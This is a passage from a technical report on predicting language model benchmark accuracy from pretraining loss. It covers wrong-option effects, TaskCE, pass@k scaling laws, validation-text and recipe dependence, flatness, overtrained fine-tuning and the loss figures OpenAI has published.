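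The Brier score was one of the continuous measures in the earlier dispute about whether sudden abilities are an artifact of scoring. It removes the jump from 0 to 1, but it is calculated from the shares, so the wrong options still affect it. It also depends on how the model spreads probability among them, so when the correct option's share is 40% on a four-option question, the score can be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.72.

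### Why some forecasts succeed anyway

Despite the trouble wrong options cause, Bhagia and colleagues could forecast MMLU to within a point using only the loss on correct answers, because their second stage is a curve fitted to real scores. The small models' scores already include the average effect of the wrong options, so the curve doesn't need to predict each one. In the example where accuracy fell to 50%, a forecaster who had seen other models with the same loss score 50% would have made the right forecast.

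Predicting accuracy from task loss works as long as the wrong options affect large models in the way the curve implies. That seems to have held fairly well in the OLMo 2 ladder. Loss and accuracy from all 16 small models fell close to a single curve on each test, with average fitting errors between 0.4% and 2.6%. When Bhagia and colleagues entered the true task loss of the larger models into these curves, the average error in accuracy was 3.7% for the 7B model and 3.5% for the 13B.

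The two studies are therefore compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues found that single questions behave erratically, while the ladder study found that the average over a benchmark can still follow a regular curve when the training recipe stays the same. Random changes on single questions also affect the average less on a large benchmark such as MMLU, but this doesn't help a forecaster who cares about a handful of particular questions.

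Probability on wrong answers doesn't explain every failed forecast. Much of the ladder's error on ARC-Easy came from the first stage, which doesn't involve wrong answers.

### Forecasting the wrong options too

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate scaling trend to each wrong option on each question. One encouraging sign in their data is that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether the trends for wrong options can be extrapolated.

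Forecasting each answer option separately would be demanding. MMLU would need about 56,000 curves, one for each of the four options on 14,042 questions, and the curves would have to be very accurate where two options have similar probabilities. In the worked example, the larger model's preferred wrong option is only 0.22 nats ahead of the correct one, so an error slightly larger than that in the gap between the two forecasts could reverse the result.

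Some evidence suggests that models' mistakes are regular enough to predict. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) estimated language models' ability using only the wrong options they chose, and this worked almost as well as using which questions they got right. The researchers call a wrong option informative if it is the most likely response at some level of ability. Many recent benchmarks have more than one such option per question. An improving model may therefore move from one typical mistake to another before it finds the right answer, while its accuracy on that question stays at zero.

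Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler approach, with one average for the whole benchmark. Their task cross-entropy, or TaskCE, is:

TaskCE = ℓ(correct) + ln Σ exp(−ℓ(option i))

averaged over all questions. If the losses are not adjusted for length, this is the negative logarithm of the correct option's share. In the worked example, it rises from 0.69 to 0.92, which correctly indicates that the larger model does worse.

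The table shows how well TaskCE forecast the two OLMo 2 models, in percentage points. A negative change means TaskCE did better than task loss.

| Test | Error through TaskCE (7B, 13B) | Change from task loss (7B, 13B) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.0, 10.4 | +8.4, +10.1 |
| HellaSwag | 5.9, 8.7 | +4.7, +6.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13.1, 12.3 | +2.7, +1.2 |
| PIQA | 2.5, 2.4 | +1.7, +1.5 |
| Social IQa | 0.5, 0.8 | −0.7, −0.9 |
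| CommonsenseQA | 1.9, 2.0 | −1.2, −1.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 3.5, 0.1 | −1.7, −3.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.5, 5.4 | −3.5, −4.6 |

TaskCE predicted accuracy better than task loss on four tests and worse on four, but it did much worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have the most questions. This happened because small errors in forecasting TaskCE have large effects on the predicted accuracy. Counting wrong options was not itself a mistake, since the second stage predicted accuracy with an average error of 2.75% when given the larger models' true TaskCE, compared with 3.6% for task loss.

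On PIQA, a small error in TaskCE can lead to a much larger error in accuracy. Each question has two options, so a model that gives them equal probability has a TaskCE of ln 2, or about 0.69. When TaskCE is 0.65, accuracy is already 83%. For the 13B model, the forecast TaskCE was off by only 0.6%, but the forecast accuracy was off by 2.9%. On ARC-Challenge, a 4.7% error in TaskCE led to a 19.5% error in accuracy.

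This narrow range probably comes from dividing each loss by the length of the answer. If the right option has a loss of 0.90 per byte and the wrong one 1.00, TaskCE is 0.64, close to the value for guessing, even though the model ranks the options correctly. Over an answer of 60 bytes, the same difference adds up to 6 nats, a very clear preference for the right option.

Bhagia and colleagues also found systematic errors in the first-stage fits. For both the smallest and the largest ladder models, the formula predicted a TaskCE that was too high for the shortest training run and too low for the longest. They therefore question whether the usual formula suits TaskCE for much longer extrapolations.

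*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tradeoff when using small models to choose training text. The researchers trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 collections of text and tried to predict which of any two collections would give the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model. With small models, the plain probability of the correct answer predicted this at least as well as measures that penalize probability on wrong answers. Accuracy and the penalizing measures tended to do better only when the small models used more than about a tenth of the 1-billion-parameter model's compute.

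Adding up the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong, also worked well at small scale. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a high total shows that the model's training data covered the subject. For a weak model, giving the wrong options a high probability can therefore be a sign of progress. Once models are strong enough to distinguish the options, the difference between the probabilities of right and wrong options becomes more useful.

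### Scoring by letter

Once a model has learned to answer by letter, it puts nearly all of its probability on the listed letters, so restricting the distribution to those letters changes very little. The loss on the correct letter then reflects the total probability on the wrong letters, but not how that probability is divided among them.

This would make letters attractive for forecasting if small models could use them, but most can't. Another difficulty is that, in the ladder results, the 7B and 13B models followed different curves from loss to accuracy with letters, so Bhagia and colleagues had to fit each one separately. With answer texts, all the models followed the same curve.

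Listing the options also makes the score depend on the list. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among correct sentences. They used the same 30 faulty sentences and varied only the correct ones, drawing 1,000 random lists for each faulty sentence and list length. The table gives accuracy for three models. The harder lists could include more complex sentences.

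| Model | Easier lists, 4 to 100 options | Harder lists, 4 to 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% to 99% | 99% to 86% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 99% to 80% | 93% to 21% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 99.8% to 71% | 81% to 14% |

The three models look almost equally good with four options on the easier lists, but their results differ widely with 100 options on the harder lists. Some of the wrong answers had little to do with the sentences. On the harder lists of 100, HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first ten positions 53 percentage points more often than the faulty sentence appeared there. Tests with extra text suggested that prompt length was not the main cause.

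The effect of adding options may still be predictable on average. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tested a small model that reads a question with its options and gives each option a probability. With K options, its accuracy followed this law:

ln(Acc/(1 − Acc)) = c − s × ln(K − 1)

Accuracy with two options sets the constant c, and s was between 0.68 and 0.88 in every test. If s is 0.8, a model that scores 90% with two options should score about 79% with four and 51% with 16. The tests used a specialized model, not a general language model, and the law describes how one model's score changes with the number of options. Before using it, a forecaster would need to know whether s stays constant as models grow.

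### Tests without options

Many abilities, such as writing code or solving math problems, do not involve choosing from a list of options. In the later study *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) forecast scores on tests without such a list. They used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They tested Pythia models of eight sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with checkpoints from throughout training.

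To estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, they sampled n answers to each problem, counted the number of correct ones, s, and calculated:

pass@k = 1 − (n − s choose k)/(n choose k)

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. For example, if 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Wrong answers disturb the forecast much less when a model's answers are sampled according to its probabilities. The chance of success on one attempt is then the total probability of all correct solutions, whether the rest is concentrated on one wrong answer or spread over thousands. If the correct option in the worked example were the only correct solution to an open question, the chance of success would rise from 2% to 4% on one attempt, and from 87% to 98% within 100 attempts. The distribution over wrong answers matters again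 if the developer always takes the model's most probable answer, because a correct answer must then be more probable than every wrong one.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared three formulas for −ln(pass@k). One uses training compute C:

−ln(pass@k) = E0 + C0/C^α

Another replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss. The third uses G, the average probability that the model gives to the benchmark's own reference solutions:

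−ln(pass@k) = ξ0 + K0 × (−ln G)^κ

They fitted all the constants separately for each k. They then left out the checkpoints that took the most compute and used the rest to forecast the 12-billion-parameter model at the end of its training.

On GSM8K, all three formulas had similar errors. With 1 or 100 attempts, the compute formula became reliable once its data included a model with about a hundredth of the target's compute. Its error in −ln(pass@k) then settled at around 10%. With 10,000 attempts, the data had to include a model with about a thirtieth of the target's compute.

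The formula based on reference solutions had much more stable constants. They were already close to their final values when the largest model in the fit had about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. This stability would be very useful for long-range forecasts, but it did not make the forecasts more accurate than those of the other formulas. On MATH, the exponent κ was stable over a factor of only about 100 in compute. The formula also covers only the second stage of a forecast. It needs the target model's value of G, which nobody can measure before training that model, so a developer would still need a first stage to predict G.

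The number of attempts changes the shape of the curve. For one attempt on GSM8K, the compute formula has a floor, E0, of about 2, which implies that pass@1 could never exceed exp(−2), or 13.5%, however much compute went into training. The formula that uses parameters and tokens has a floor of 3.87, which implies a limit of 2%. Models with newer recipes do far better than either limit, so we can learn little about the test itself from these limits. The floor disappears at around 100 attempts for the compute formula and 300 for the other. The exponent α also rises, from about 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000, so performance improves faster with compute. On MATH, some of the floor remained even with 10,000 attempts.

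Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that the compute formula follows from the one with parameters and tokens if every model divides its compute between the two in the best way. If β and γ are the exponents for parameters and tokens, then:

α = 1/(1/β + 1/γ)

For example, if β and γ are both 0.4, α is 0.2. A model that departs from the best division does worse than the compute formula predicts. Pythia models often depart from it because the small ones were trained on as much text as the large ones. This may be why the formula with separate terms fitted the data more closely, though it did not forecast the largest model much better.

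It remains unclear why the reference solutions are so informative. A math problem can have a huge number of valid solutions, but the benchmark contains only one. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge they have no explanation, and they tested only one family of models.

Magnusson and colleagues' results suggest that how well the probability of correct answers predicts accuracy depends on the task. On two programming benchmarks, small models' accuracy was almost useless for predicting which training text would be best, but the probability they gave the reference solutions predicted it correctly about 80% of the time. On two math benchmarks, including GSM8K, neither measure helped predict the best text. The small models' results predicted which text would lead the larger models to give the reference solutions the highest probability, but not which would lead them to solve the most problems. One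 possible reason is that even the 1-billion-parameter models were too weak at math for their accuracy to rank the texts reliably. Another is that a model can learn to imitate the style of a worked solution without getting better at reaching the right answer.

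## How data, choice of test and training recipe change the link

The OLMo 2 ladder predicted scores on several tests well, partly because Bhagia and colleagues trained the small models on the same mix of text as the large ones and tested them all the same way. But developers usually change their data between models, and they may care about tests that were not chosen for being predictable.

### Six ways for a score to change

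Lourie, Hu and Cho took the results that Gadre and colleagues had published and examined all 46 tests one at a time, where the original forecast had averaged 17. They looked for tests whose scores follow a curve such as:

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

Here y is the score, x is the loss on a validation text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each test. A test counts as predictable if a plot of y against exp(c × x) is close to a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tests (39%) met this standard. The other 28 fell into five patterns, and the table illustrates each with one test. Only the CommonsenseQA example comes from Gadre and colleagues' data, and the inverse scaling example is invented.

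| Pattern | What the score does as loss falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | gets worse | completing proverbs with an unusual ending |
| Nonmonotonic | changes direction, for example rising and then falling | CommonsenseQA |
| Noisy | improves, but with a lot of scatter | WinoGrande in the OLMo 2 ladder |
| Trendless | shows no clear direction | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) in the DataDecide models |
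| Breakthrough | stays flat, then climbs steeply | MMLU in Du and colleagues' models |

Inverse scaling can happen because pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people usually write. Suppose the correct answers on a test are well-known proverbs with the last word changed. A model with a lower loss gives the usual last word a higher probability, so it may get more of these questions wrong.

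The figure of 39% depends on a strict standard. Lourie and colleagues classify sigmoid curves as breakthroughs because they are hard to extrapolate from the flat part, yet most two-stage forecasts use a sigmoid. A forecaster with models on the steep part could still predict scores on some of these tests. Small benchmarks also make scores look noisy. But no sigmoid can fit a score that rises and then falls, and better sampling would not remove inverse scaling.

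### A different validation text can reverse the ranking

Gadre and colleagues trained models on several collections of text, including C4 and RedPajama. Comparing these models requires measuring their losses on the same text, and Lourie and colleagues show that the choice of text matters a great deal. They measured loss on either C4 or a collection of code in 100 programming languages, and looked at two tests, HellaSwag and CoQA. CoQA asks conversational questions about a passage.

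| Test | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | both training texts give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The models and their scores are the same in both columns. Only the horizontal position of each point has changed.

The likely reason is that RedPajama includes a good deal of code and C4 has very little. Suppose two models both score 50% on HellaSwag and have a loss of 3.0 on web text, but the one trained partly on code has a code loss of 1.2 and the other has 2.0. They look equally good when compared by web-text loss. But when compared by code loss, the model trained without code reaches 50% at a loss of 2.0, where a model trained partly on code would still be small and weak. This makes the training text without code seem better for HellaSwag, when the only difference is that the model trained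 on it is worse at predicting code.

A developer choosing between two training texts could end up picking either one, depending on which validation text they use. Lourie and colleagues do not offer a rule for choosing the validation text.

### The same test in two studies

Lourie and colleagues also compared results from Gadre and colleagues with results from Magnusson and colleagues' DataDecide project on ten tests that both had used. They measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints, covering five model sizes, five training texts and eight points in training. The two projects shared some training texts but used different model architectures and testing software. Their prompts also differed, and sometimes so did the number of solved examples or answer options.

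On three of the ten tests, the trends clearly differed:

- CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre and colleagues' data and followed a clean curve in DataDecide. Gadre and colleagues' version had fewer answer options.
- MMLU improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter were very different.
- BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide and a visible one in the other data.

Lourie and colleagues attribute the BoolQ result to the narrow range of losses in the DataDecide models. If accuracy rises 10 points for every nat that loss falls, models whose losses span 2 nats will differ by up to 20 points, which is easy to detect, but models whose losses span 0.2 nats will differ by at most 2 points, about the sampling error on a test with 500 questions. Some tests that appear to show no trend may therefore be predictable over a wider range of losses.

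Mistakes in testing software can also change a trend. Lourie and colleagues left Social IQa out of their analysis because Gadre and colleagues ran at least some of their experiments with a version of the software that marked wrong answers as correct.

They acknowledge that both datasets may share biases they missed, and that better measurement and fitting methods may make more tests predictable. Their result describes current practice, so it does not show that 61% of abilities are inherently unpredictable.

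*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* also found that individual tests behave in many different ways, though it notes that performance averaged over many areas follows smooth curves. Gadre and colleagues forecast only an average over selected tests, so the irregular tests do not refute their forecast. But a smooth average gives little help in predicting a single dangerous ability, which could follow any of the six patterns.

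### Predicting one loss from another

If new training text changes the curve, the developer needs to know by how much. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a formula that converts losses from one text to another. They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six text collections. Some collections were mostly web pages, one was mathematical and one was entirely code.

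They first paired models with the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training text. If one model has loss L0 on its own text, its partner's loss L1 on the other text is roughly:

L1 = K × (L0 − E0)^κ + E1

E0 and E1 are the lowest losses that any model could reach on the two texts, and K and κ are fitted constants. With invented values of E0 = 2.0, E1 = 0.8, K = 0.6 and κ = 1, a model with a loss of 3.0 on web pages has an excess loss of 1.0. The paired model trained on code should have a loss of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. In the fitted curves, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. Excess loss therefore falls at a similar rate on very different texts, though its size can differ a lot.

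Converting an existing first-stage formula from another text reduces the number of models needed to fit one for new data. A formula fitted from scratch to eight models on the new text explained between 45% and 97.5% of the variation in loss across all 88 models. A formula converted using the same eight models explained about 99% in every case, which was almost as good as fitting one to all 88.

The same kind of formula also links a single model's loss on its training text to its loss on another text. Here, E1 is the lowest loss on the second text that a model could reach by training only on the first. For models trained on ordinary web pages, the lowest reachable loss on code can be far higher than what training on code would achieve. Their loss on code also improves less and less as their web loss falls.

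On multiple-choice tests, by contrast, the researchers usually found that task loss fell faster as pretraining loss approached its minimum, which corresponds to a κ below 1. If κ is 0.5 and K is 1, reducing the excess pretraining loss from 1.00 to 0.81 lowers task loss by 0.10, while an equal reduction from 0.36 to 0.17 lowers it by 0.19. The researchers suggest that the material on such tests is rare in the training text, so models learn it only when they are large or late in training.

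In a harder test, the researchers predicted the task loss of models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with about 20 times as much compute as the largest of the small models. They assumed that a developer had already trained one of these large models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and eight small models on a new dataset. The table gives the average error in the predicted task loss of a large model trained on the new dataset.

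| Test | Using the existing large model's training loss | Using its task loss | Using compute and the small models only | Assuming the task loss stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

The last column shows how much the training text matters. Converting from the existing model's training loss worked about as well as extrapolating from compute, or somewhat better, but it requires an already-trained large model. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also warn that E0 and E1 are hard to estimate, and they expect errors in them to cause most failures in longer extrapolations.

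These are forecasts of loss, and the step to accuracy adds its own error.

### Which parts of a recipe matter

A new model may also have a new tokenizer, architecture or optimizer. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested these changes separately with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted each model's task loss against its loss on validation text, then changed one part of the recipe, trained again from scratch and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve. When they lacked the compute to train a combination, they used public models that matched in the other respects.

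Only changing the training text shifted the curve much. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture usually made little difference, as long as the researchers measured loss in bits per byte when tokenizers differed. Changing the model size, context length (how much text a model can use at once), learning rate or other optimizer settings made almost no difference.

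The architecture result is striking because Llama and Mamba are very different designs. Llama is a transformer, the usual design, which uses attention to look back at earlier tokens, while Mamba carries a running summary of the text forward. The table shows models with about 420 million parameters after training on about 8 billion tokens. The validation loss is an average over five collections of text, and the task loss over five tests.

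| Training text | Architecture | Validation loss | Task loss | MMLU task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same validation loss, but their MMLU task losses are 2.24 and 5.33. The two trained on the Pile have the lowest validation loss but do much worse on MMLU than the FineWeb-Edu models. This makes sense because MMLU consists of exam questions and FineWeb-Edu consists of educational pages. The C4 models are slightly ahead on HellaSwag, which uses everyday scenes.

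Some public models fell on a different curve from the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained, although the training text and architecture matched. The public models use weight tying, which means they use the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them. The researchers suspect that this explains the difference but did not test it. They also point to earlier work in which gradually adding layers to a model during training changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy. Chen and colleagues' models that grew during training may be another example, since they had a slightly lower answer loss than other models with the same pretraining loss.

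A bigger limitation is that the experiments measured task loss, which does not take into account the probability the model gives to the wrong options. One Mamba model's task loss on ARC-Challenge followed the curve well, even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues assume that, for fixed data, capability depends only on pretraining loss, and they say this rule fails when the data change. They trained transformers that rescale their internal signals either before or after each processing step. Both designs followed the same curve from pretraining loss to accuracy on tests such as ARC-Easy. This is some evidence for the rule, but only on easy tests, because the models had at most 134 million parameters.

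Pooling models trained on many texts makes forecasts less useful for choosing between training runs. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tested how often forecasts picked the better of two runs with different settings. A sigmoid fitted to average loss was right 63.7% of the time, even with the true final losses, compared with 76.6% for the paper's neural network and 50% for guessing.

### Equal loss with different ability

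Two models with the same training text, architecture and loss can still differ in ability. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* demonstrated this with artificial text, for which the researchers could calculate the lowest possible loss. They generated sentences from a random grammar, a process with hidden states, and an existing language model limited to 2,000 common tokens. Their models learned to fill in a missing token from the words on both sides rather than to predict the next token.

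Researchers found three ways to produce models with different abilities at nearly the same pretraining loss. The first was to keep training after the loss had stopped falling, which continued to raise accuracy. The second was to use a larger model, which raised accuracy by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the text. The third was to add a training objective designed to worsen the model's performance on later tasks without raising its loss.

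The table compares ordinary training with this adversarial training in a model with 235 million parameters. In each task, a simple classifier learned to identify hidden grammatical symbols from each model's internal representation of a sentence. The look-up table represents each sentence by the true token probabilities.

| | Pretraining loss | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
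| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the best possible loss but the worst accuracy. This result is hard to reconcile with Saunshi and colleagues' theory, which explains success at classification by how closely a model's probabilities match the true ones. Ordinary models evidently learn something useful that their probabilities alone do not provide.

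The researchers explain the differences by flatness. At a flat minimum, small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, while at a sharp one they raise it a lot. If every parameter receives an independent random nudge with variance σ², the loss rises by about:

(σ²/2) × Tr(H)

Tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, adds up how steeply the loss curves upward along each parameter. On another grammatical task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and 55.7% accuracy, while the adversarial model had a trace of 19.3 and 50.2% accuracy. The same small change to the parameters would raise the adversarial model's loss about 2.4 times as much.

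Training can find flatter minima because the parameters keep moving even when the average loss is at its minimum. They keep moving because each update uses a random sample of text, and text is never fully predictable. The researchers prove that, with a small learning rate and some conditions on the shape of the loss, this movement gradually shifts the model through the set of best solutions toward flatter ones. This would explain why extra training helps after the loss has stopped falling. A larger model can also represent any solution available to a smaller one, along with many others, some of them flatter. As model size increased on the grammar text, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

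It is less clear why a flat solution should be better at other tasks. The researchers prove this only for a toy language of matching brackets, where one solution counts the brackets and another in effect memorizes the sentences. The counting solution is flatter and also works on new tasks. For their other data, they show only a correlation between flatness and performance on other tasks.

These experiments prove that equal loss does not guarantee equal ability, but they give little evidence of how often the difference matters. Their models were at or near the lowest possible loss, which large language models trained on real text have not reached. In ordinary training, far from that minimum, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that model size had almost no effect on task loss at a given validation loss.

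### When longer pretraining hurts fine-tuning

A lower pretraining loss helps only if the benefit lasts through post-training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The base model improved on every test as pretraining continued from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on conversations, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC than the 2.3-trillion-token version. Its performance fell to that of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

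The checkpoints came from one training run, so they were saved at different learning rates. To rule this out as the cause, the researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added the same amount of random noise to each model's parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity.

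An invented example shows how this can cancel out the benefit of training.

| Pretraining | Perplexity of the base model | Added by the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Medium | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Long | 17 | 4 | 21 |

The base model keeps improving, but its sensitivity eventually grows faster than its perplexity falls. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A smaller learning rate reduces the damage but can also prevent the model from learning the new task.

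This result need not conflict with the finding that longer training leads to flatter solutions, where random noise should do less harm. That finding applies once the loss has stopped falling, while Springer and colleagues' models were still improving.

It is unclear how common the problem is in large models. Under the same conditions, OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B began to get worse at about 2,500. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, which the researchers did not establish, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach that point at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Developers who train small models on very long runs have reason to check for it.

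A two-stage forecast fitted to base models would miss such a decline, because it predicts a better score whenever loss falls. The decline also qualifies Snell and colleagues' finding that checkpoints with the same pretraining loss reach similar scores after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned on the same kind of question they tested, whereas Springer and colleagues also measured abilities that the fine-tuning data did not cover.

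### Weighting the tokens that matter

If the average loss combines useful tokens with irrelevant ones, a weighted average might work for models trained on different text. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, learn a set of weights for each test. Their score for a model is:

C = −(1/n) × Σ w_i × ln p_i

Here p_i is the probability the model gives to token i of a validation text, w_i is that token's weight and n is the number of characters. With equal weights, C is the ordinary loss per character. A sigmoid then converts C to accuracy.

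A separate language model with 1.8 billion parameters assigns a weight to each token through an added layer. Starting from initial weights, the researchers fit the sigmoid to the known scores of many models, then adjust the added layer to reduce the remaining error, and repeat both steps. The validation text contains only 550 examples, drawn from benchmarks and worked solutions. In a puzzle where players swap colored balls, the method gave high weights to tokens that a model can predict only by keeping track of the swaps.

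They used more than 50 open models from several developers, fitted the method mostly to the smaller ones and tested it on larger ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, converted from the mean squared errors they report. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and CMMLU is a Chinese exam benchmark.

| Test | Weighted tokens | All tokens equally | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
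| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

Weighting greatly reduced the error on five of the six tests and slightly increased it on HellaSwag. Forecasts from task loss had large errors, shown in the last column, though in the OLMo 2 ladder they predicted MMLU to within a point. The ladder's models all shared one recipe, while Ge and colleagues mixed developers, training texts, and base and post-trained models.

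The researchers also trained two series of models on different proportions of the same sources. Their weighted score predicted accuracy with an error of about 1 point. However, they fitted the weights partly on early checkpoints from both series, so this result does not show that the method works for a completely new recipe.

The weighted method had far more freedom to fit the data than the two ordinary losses, which were fitted with only a sigmoid. Its success on the larger models is still evidence that the weights capture something general. But those forecasts used the large models' actual token probabilities. A developer planning a training run would first have to predict the weighted loss from training scale, and Ge and colleagues did not test that step. The method also can't learn weights for an ability until some models show it.

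### What has to stay fixed

A curve from loss to accuracy should apply to a new model if the model was trained on the same text as the models used to fit the curve, with the same proportions of sources and the same filtering. A developer who removes hazardous material for safety therefore needs a new curve. The validation text must also stay the same, as must the test's prompts, solved examples, answer options and scoring. Using a curve for base models to forecast post-trained ones requires checking the effect of fine-tuning.

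Within those limits, the developer can change the model's size, context length and ordinary optimizer settings. Changing the architecture or tokenizer is probably safe if the loss is measured in bits per byte, but most of the evidence for this is about task loss. Weight tying and models that grow during training need a separate check.

When the data change, the developer can train a few small models on the new text and check whether their scores fall on the old curve. This works only for tests on which the small models score above chance.

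## The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

The models that AI companies sell rarely meet those conditions, because a developer may change the training text, tokenizer and post-training all at once. Companies also seldom publish their losses, so outsiders could not check whether more capable products had lower losses. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki released OpenAI's loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's loss curve on December 4.

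### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measures the loss of its base models on a fixed, held-out sample of its own source code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Pachocki connects GPT-3.5's loss with fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT.

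The geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave the actual next token was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a mean probability of about 50%.

Pachocki thinks loss matters so much because a good predictor is also a good compressor. With a suitable code, a token that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. He argues that most other techniques in modern AI only use the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large body of text.

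thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

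The expected date of the next set of abilities depends heavily on whether the loss falls at the new rate or the old one. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and 2.7 years at the old one. The new rate may not last, since it is based on less than a year of models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If so, part of the fall came from catching up and would not be repeated.

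### Matching abilities to losses afterwards

OpenAI's figures show that one can identify, in hindsight, the loss at which a model gained an ability, but not that anyone could have predicted the ability from the loss. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss values.

Loss has fallen as abilities have grown, so it is easy to match each new ability to a loss value afterwards. If the mathematical results had come at 0.80 or 0.72, that number would have gone into the list instead. The models at 0.76 also had newer post-training than GPT-4, and OpenAI has no comparison in which only the loss changed. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found are better evidence in this respect, because models of three sizes, trained on the same text, crossed them at about the same loss.

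Raschka finds it fascinating how well OpenAI's loss still tracks perceived real-world performance. That is a reason to take the measure seriously, but a developer can't tell from such a correlation whether the next model will be able to break into a computer network, for example.

Pachocki's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast made in advance, but it doesn't specify which new capabilities will appear. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that nobody may be testing for them today. Many developments could count as transformative, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

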